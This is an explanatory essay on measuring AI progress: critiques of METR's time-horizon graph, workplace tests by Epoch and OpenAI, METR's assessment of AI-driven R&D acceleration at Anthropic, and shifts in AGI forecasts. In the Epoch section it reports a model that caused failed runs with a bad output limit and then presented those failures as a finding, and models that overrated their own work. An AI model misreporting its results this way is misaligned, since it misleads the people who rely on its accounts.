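Becker suggests that AI output might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before programmers could accept it with little checking. This is a guess, and METR did not measure it. If the AI succeeded on 97% of the 60-minute tasks, and the programmer spent five minutes on each task and did the failed ones by hand, the average would be 5 + 0.03 × 60, or about 7 minutes, nearly nine times as fast as working by hand. Gains at work could therefore stay small through several rounds of benchmark improvement, then grow quickly once people no longer had to check everything.

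### Is the time horizon any good?

METR's graph of time horizons became one of the best-known charts in AI, and some people drew conclusions from it that METR's data can't support. The harshest criticism comes from Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, who argues that "the METR graph cannot be saved". His objections mostly concern the human times:

- **Few people.** METR had 286 successful human attempts at the 97 tasks that make up most of the range from one minute to several hours, or about three per task. It found most of the people through its staff's contacts.
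- **Hourly pay.** People earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for finishing tasks and for being the fastest. Anyone who didn't expect to be the fastest could earn more by working slowly.
- **Time spent on reading.** On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.
- **Public answers.** About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplied those 97 have published solutions, which models may have seen in training.

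Witkin also relies heavily on the difference in speed between maintainers and outsiders. He argues that if a job takes an outsider five hours and a specialist one hour, calling it a five-hour task is misleading when asking whether AI could replace the specialist.

Kwa and colleagues had partly anticipated this, arguing that even if all their times were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead to agents that can do days or weeks of human work within a decade. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so at seven months per doubling, an error that large would delay any given horizon by less than two years.

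That reply works only if the error is about the same for short and long tasks, and Witkin thinks it isn't. Suppose the measured horizon grows from 1 minute to 64 minutes in 42 months, which is six doublings, or one every seven months. If a specialist could do the 64-minute tasks in 16 minutes but no one could do the 1-minute tasks any faster, the real growth would be only four doublings, or one every 10.5 months. METR's published confidence intervals don't account for this possibility because they treat the human times as exact.

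*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) has since tested part of this objection by rerunning the analysis with uncertainty in how long the tasks took people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less reliable. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR had ignored, would raise them by 28% to 47%. Whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, couldn't be determined from the data.

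Human time may also measure difficulty for AI better at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph.

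Witkin is right that a horizon doesn't measure how much of a specialist's work an AI can take over. But he goes too far in concluding that the graph shows almost nothing, because models clearly did improve quickly at these tasks.

METR's own position is closer to Witkin's than the graph's reputation suggests. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, who works at METR, telling *MIT Technology Review* that people overinterpret the graph in several ways. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the suite to 228 tasks, acknowledges that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and that the times for the rest were estimates. The choice of tasks also affected the trend, since horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 with the expanded suite, compared with every 165 days with the old one.

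By early 2026, the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But Cotra had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March considered this much too conservative.

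### METR's November 2026 update

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update on 20 November. In the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment tasks than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by *MIT Technology Review*. In one new task, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers, who didn't find any of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

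Models' judgment also improved. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while those from a year earlier were "clearly below" it. This seems to conflict with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless a design could meet METR's bar without being useful. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

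Judgment may lag behind because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. This is easy when a program can check the answer, as in much of coding and mathematics, but hard when nobody will know for months whether a research idea was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that tasks with less easily checked answers may not have sped up as much. If so, automatically scored benchmarks overstate progress on other work, because their tasks are the kind that companies can most easily train models on.

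### Agents at work inside AI companies

Two days before METR's update, OpenAI published a similar comparison, *Research acceleration* (2026), which looks at how its own researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents completed 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help. Success also varied by type of task, which a single time horizon would hide. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model.

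Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR's trend. Extending the trend to September 2026 gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached 12 minutes on METR's benchmark in early 2025.

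The comparison is not quite fair. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from scores on an index of other benchmarks rather than measuring it directly. Requests that nobody could have fulfilled also make an 80% threshold harder for agents to reach, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR corrects or removes benchmark tasks with confusing instructions, but employees still give confusing instructions at work.

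In OpenAI's data, task length also seems to predict failure less well at work than on the benchmark. On the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent that manages 80% of 12-minute tasks would manage only 28% of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents managed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. Perhaps many of their failures were due less to length than to missing information or unclear instructions, which can affect short tasks as easily as long ones.

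### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, rather than on artificial tasks. Its researchers graded the results themselves instead of scoring them automatically, using a list of requirements for each task and the standard they expect of an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

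In the first round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. The score also doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

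Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. However, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

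A model can average 82% and still finish no tasks, because a piece of work usually has to meet all of its requirements. If a task had ten requirements and a model had an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all ten only about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). With a 65% chance, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows how quickly small shortcomings reduce the chance of finishing a task.

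The models also tended to stick with their first attempt, and they rated their own work above better work by people. That makes it harder to save time by having a model check itself, so Epoch's staff have to do the checking. Epoch is one small research organization with demanding standards, and a business that needed only a rough draft might accept much of what Epoch rejected.

By October, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test. Epoch now partly automates chart-making.

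## What the evidence meant for forecasts of transformative AI

Disappointing workplace results could count against forecasts of transformative AI in three ways. AI might have been less capable than its benchmark scores suggested. It might not have been speeding up AI research, in which case the feedback loop behind the fastest forecasts had not yet started. Or it might have been capable enough but spreading too slowly to transform the economy soon. These arguments rely on different studies, and any one of them could be right even if the other two were wrong.

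### Scores that overstate ability

There is good evidence that AI models were less useful in 2025 than their benchmark scores suggested. Project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's tests, and the programmers in METR's trial had to modify the AI's output. Training data may also have inflated some scores, and Witkin estimates that almost two-thirds of the tasks in METR's main collection carry some risk of this.

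But inflated scores imply a long delay to transformative AI only if real ability is also growing more slowly than the scores. A constant error matters little, as Kwa and colleagues argued about their own measure. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. At the tenfold rate, even the 133-fold gap Naam calculated between METR's trend and OpenAI's internal results would mean a delay of only about 2.1 years.

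The post forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies are using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. At the old rate of threefold growth a year, the 133-fold gap would equal about 4.5 years of growth.

People who expect transformative AI soon usually reply that the tools are improving quickly. That is a good answer if the improvement is real. The ten programmers who returned for METR's second trial probably got some benefit from AI, which suggests that the tools were becoming more useful as their benchmark scores rose, though the data are poor. The reply would fail if models were memorizing more and more of the benchmark answers, because their scores would then be rising faster than their ability.

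### The missing feedback loop

METR's first trial found a slowdown, so it provided no evidence that AI was speeding up AI research. This would count against short timelines only if engineers at AI companies resembled the trial's 16 programmers and the lack of a speedup lasted.

On the first premise, the usual reply is that experts working on familiar code are an unusually hard case for AI. That is a good reason not to apply the result to most programmers, but it's less helpful here, because engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic are also experts who know their own code. A better reply is that their projects are newer and their tools are stronger. He and colleagues found that one company's gains came mostly in code repositories created since 2022. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have more powerful models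 than they release, and run them with far more computing power than anyone else. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.)

As for whether the lack of a speedup would last, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published a simple model in 2026 that shows how quickly things could change. It predicts when AI companies will have an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

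months to automated coder = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

Here U₀ is the current uplift in coding, U₁ is the uplift an automated coder would bring, and D is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x, 20x and five months, so the wait would be 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. He treats 1.04x, the lower of the two estimates from METR's second trial, as something like a lower bound on the current uplift. With that value, the wait would be about 44 months.

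The date therefore shifts by 21 months depending on whether AI makes programmers twice as fast or hardly any faster. The doubling time matters at least as much, since a value of ten months would increase that shift to 42 months. The result of METR's first trial can't be used in the formula, because an uplift of 0.84x is a gain of −0.16, which stays negative however many times it doubles.

In the model, a small effect today can become a large one in three years. But the model assumes steady doubling, so it doesn't show that the large effect is coming. The slowdown was therefore decent evidence that the loop wasn't running fast in early 2025, but weak evidence about 2028.

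### Slow adoption

Most firms were slow to benefit from AI, however capable it was. Nine in ten executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had seen no effect on productivity. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, slower code review seems to have used up much of the time that programmers saved.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known statement of a view that fits these findings. Narayanan and Kapoor count even transformative technologies, such as electricity and the internet, as "normal", and they put AI in the same category. They object to the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

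Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine as an example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. But they think people could also look for ways to make trials faster, such as testing more drugs in computer simulations.

This argument works well against a forecast that AI will transform the whole economy in two or three years. It is much weaker against a forecast that AI research will speed up, because that could happen inside a handful of companies. A bank that takes two years to approve a chatbot does not slow down researchers at Anthropic. The argument rules out a fast feedback loop only if AI companies face the same delays as banks. They probably face some of them, such as code review, but they adopt their own tools early and have a strong incentive to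 remove the obstacles.

Another, more ambitious reply is that a superintelligent AI would overcome any remaining obstacles in the rest of the economy. Kapoor and colleagues call this "technological determinism". The claim is hard to test before such an AI exists, and it doesn't support forecasts of large economic effects from weaker systems.

Revenue is a more practical reason to doubt that adoption was slow. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or about 15-fold over the two years. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI less than tripled between September 2023 and late 2025. Both figures can be right if existing customers spent much more. This suggests that some users were getting more out of AI than adoption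 rates implied, or at least expected to.

### What people concluded in 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay on 15 April 2025, three months before METR published its trial. The summer's findings may have won them readers, but can't have prompted their argument.

METR's researchers didn't conclude that powerful AI was far away. METR wrote in August that many of them worried humanity was unprepared to handle highly capable AI systems safely.

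Other people became more skeptical because of benchmark results, which had little to do with workplaces. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, the forum user tdko pointed out that its time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, only five minutes more than the previous best. The fastest-growing curve in AI 2027's forecast reached four hours by the end of the year, so horizons would have had to grow nearly tenfold in a few months to match it. Scores on SWE-bench were also behind, at 75% when the scenario called for 85% by the end of the month. These results would have been a reason to expect slower progress even without METR's study of how long programmers took to complete tasks.

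The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had launched AI 2027 on his show in April by interviewing two of its authors. On 17 October he released an interview with Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who expected progress to take much longer. A look back at AI 2027 by the research company FutureSearch (2025) quotes Karpathy's answer when asked about the bottlenecks for coding agents: "Actually making it work." METR's programmers had reported something similar, though neither man mentioned the trial in that exchange. FutureSearch had helped write the scenario's timelines forecast but had been skeptical from the start, predicting that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought.

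### How far two forecasters moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists past forecasts by Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each date is a median, meaning the forecaster thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would arrive by then.

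| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 – January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Expectations cooled between April 2025 and January 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's three and a half, if a year given without a month means the middle of that year, as it does in the project's own graph. Kokotajlo thought AGI was about three years away at the start of that period and five years away at the end.

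Lifland attributed the two-year change in July 2025 to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift", but didn't say how much was due to each. Downlift, the opposite of uplift, almost certainly refers to the slowdown METR had reported that month. The further two-year change in November came from early results of a new forecasting model.

Kokotajlo doesn't mention the trial in any of the remarks quoted for these dates. His median had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument about the gaps between benchmark performance and real engineering work. In August he gave the new date after talking with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared. In November he said that things were going somewhat slower than in AI 2027. The trial may have influenced him indirectly, but Lifland's July change is the only one in the table that can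 fairly be credited to it, and only in part.

Wiblin said in January 2026 that short timelines had swept the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, and that forecasts had since become longer than they were before those models appeared. That is true of Kokotajlo's forecast, whose median in early 2024 was 2027, but Lifland's had only returned to where it was in mid-2024. Two colleagues can't represent the AI world, but their forecasts suggest that the swing was a few years among people who thought about the question full time.

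News coverage exaggerated and oversimplified the change. The AI Futures Project complained that *The Guardian* and others had treated 2027 as a confident prediction, when it was the forecasters' most likely year and their medians were later. Several articles then compared that year with a median from the new model. A single forecast can have a most likely year of 2027 and a median of 2030, so a gap between the two doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

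One could also take transformative AI seriously and still reject the earliest dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance that Anthropic would be right at around 6%.

By mid-2026 the cooling had stopped. The AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter, and that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in its AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of that speed, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the shortfall arose because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up software research when the scenario began in 2025. The newer forecasts aren't quite comparable with the old ones because they assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, which by itself makes the dates somewhat earlier.

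### Anthropic's early evidence of acceleration

Later evidence bears most directly on the argument about the feedback loop. Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic, and at first it consisted of staff surveys and counts of code.

Surveys of Anthropic employees seemed to show explosive growth in the uplift from AI. Employees put the uplift in their work at 1.25x in September 2025 and at 4x in April 2026, with a model called Mythos Preview. The gain above 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this doubling time to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

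The project accepted that employees probably overestimate their uplift, but argued that this wouldn't affect the trend much unless the bias was growing. But exaggeration by a constant factor would also affect it substantially. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 ÷ 0.84). Dividing both survey results by 1.5 gives 0.83x and 2.7x. AI would still have become far more useful, but there would be no doubling time to calculate, because the first figure is below 1. The two surveys also differed in that the earlier one gives a median for people chosen from the heaviest users of Claude Code.

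In a review published in May, METR (2026) said that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered what the 4x would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and giving them up for employees who did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought this very unlikely, but said that believing it would be a reason to shorten timelines radically.

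The code counts were harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), of METR, argued that the increase still implied an uplift of more than 2x for researchers, provided the code was as good and concise as before, but others at METR disagreed.

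A simple model shows how one could get such a figure. Suppose research output depends equally on code and on other work, in the standard form economists call Cobb-Douglas:

output = code^½ × other work^½

If code has a weight of one-half, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8, even if the other work stays the same. If its weight is only one-third, output doubles. But if eight times as many lines are worth only three times as much, output rises to about 1.7 times its original level in the first case and 1.4 times in the second. Demirer and colleagues had found developers on GitHub writing far more code but releasing only a little more software, so the assumption about code quality matters a lot.

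### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR gained access to better data. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records of benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

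The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's plainer summary that Anthropic seemed to have made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two.

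That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4x. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later growth look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz notes that with released models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that harder to believe, and raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

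Faster progress need not be due to AI. METR was confident that growth in training compute hadn't caused it, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% applies to the extra speed, so a rough estimate of AI research acceleration is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7x

Using 1.4x instead of 1.9x gives about 1.3x. Both are well above what the 2025 trial would have suggested.

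Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also called off a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

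These are good reasons to treat the 80% as an informed opinion, but weak reasons to suspect that the whole result is an advertisement, because Anthropic had publicly claimed less. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

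The result surprised people who had followed the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Mowshowitz thought METR's team had not expected much acceleration either, and he says the assessment led many people to shorten their timelines. If so, a study of one company may have shifted more forecasts than METR's trial did in 2025.

### From twice the progress to ten times the speed

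Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that the finding was more dramatic than it sounded. Cotra reasoned that researchers' work is only one input to AI progress, so it must have sped up by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

The first step separates better software from bigger training runs. If each normally contributes half of progress, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple for total progress to double, because ½ + ½ × 3 = 2. Cotra's range for this step is about 2x to 3x. The second step separates researchers' labor from the computing power they need for experiments. If the two matter equally, in the same Cobb-Douglas form as above, and AI speeds up only the labor, labor must rise by the square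 of the increase in software progress, or roughly 4x to 9x. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the current figure is 10x, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

Cotra calls this very uncertain, and applying the same steps to METR's other estimates shows why. The table below assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that software and training compute each contribute half of normal progress. It leaves out the final adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

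| Measured pace | Pace due to AI | Software progress | Researchers' speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 1.08x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 1.4x | 1.32x | 1.6x | 2.7x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 2.4x | 6x |
| 2.9x | 2.52x | 4.0x | 16x |

Squaring turns a moderate disagreement about benchmarks into a much larger one about people's uplift. Cotra found it encouraging that Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12x, but the agreement is less impressive when the range is this wide.

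Cotra writes in the subtitle of the post that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The main remaining dispute is whether it will. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions include the details of the bottlenecks.

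### Acceleration and open-ended research

Kapoor and colleagues published their position five days after METR's assessment. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, take the possibility of recursive self-improvement seriously and call advanced AI "transformative". They seem to mean that it will be transformative as electricity was, at a speed that depends on how quickly people and organizations change. But they think most tests of whether AI can improve itself use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a "growing chasm" between those tests and open-ended work.

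The argument about inflated scores was missing the premise that the gap is growing. If it is, adding a year or two to the forecast won't correct for it. The evidence offered for this is still thin. AI agents wrote research papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. That shows a large gap, but it would take repeated tests to show that the gap is growing.

The rejected papers don't contradict METR's finding. METR measured how fast a company's staff improved its models with AI's help, while Kapoor and colleagues tested whether agents could do research by themselves. A tool that can't write an acceptable paper could still double a laboratory's pace if people choose the questions and AI does most of the coding. METR also says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of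 life". METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues agree progress has been rapid.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how far the speedup can go while people still have to supply the judgment. If researchers spend a fifth of their time on judgment and AI doesn't help with it, they can become at most five times as fast, even if everything else is instant. A speedup of 2.7x is possible under that limit but 10x is not, so if Cotra's guess is right, AI must already be helping with much of the judgment. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their test regularly as models improve.
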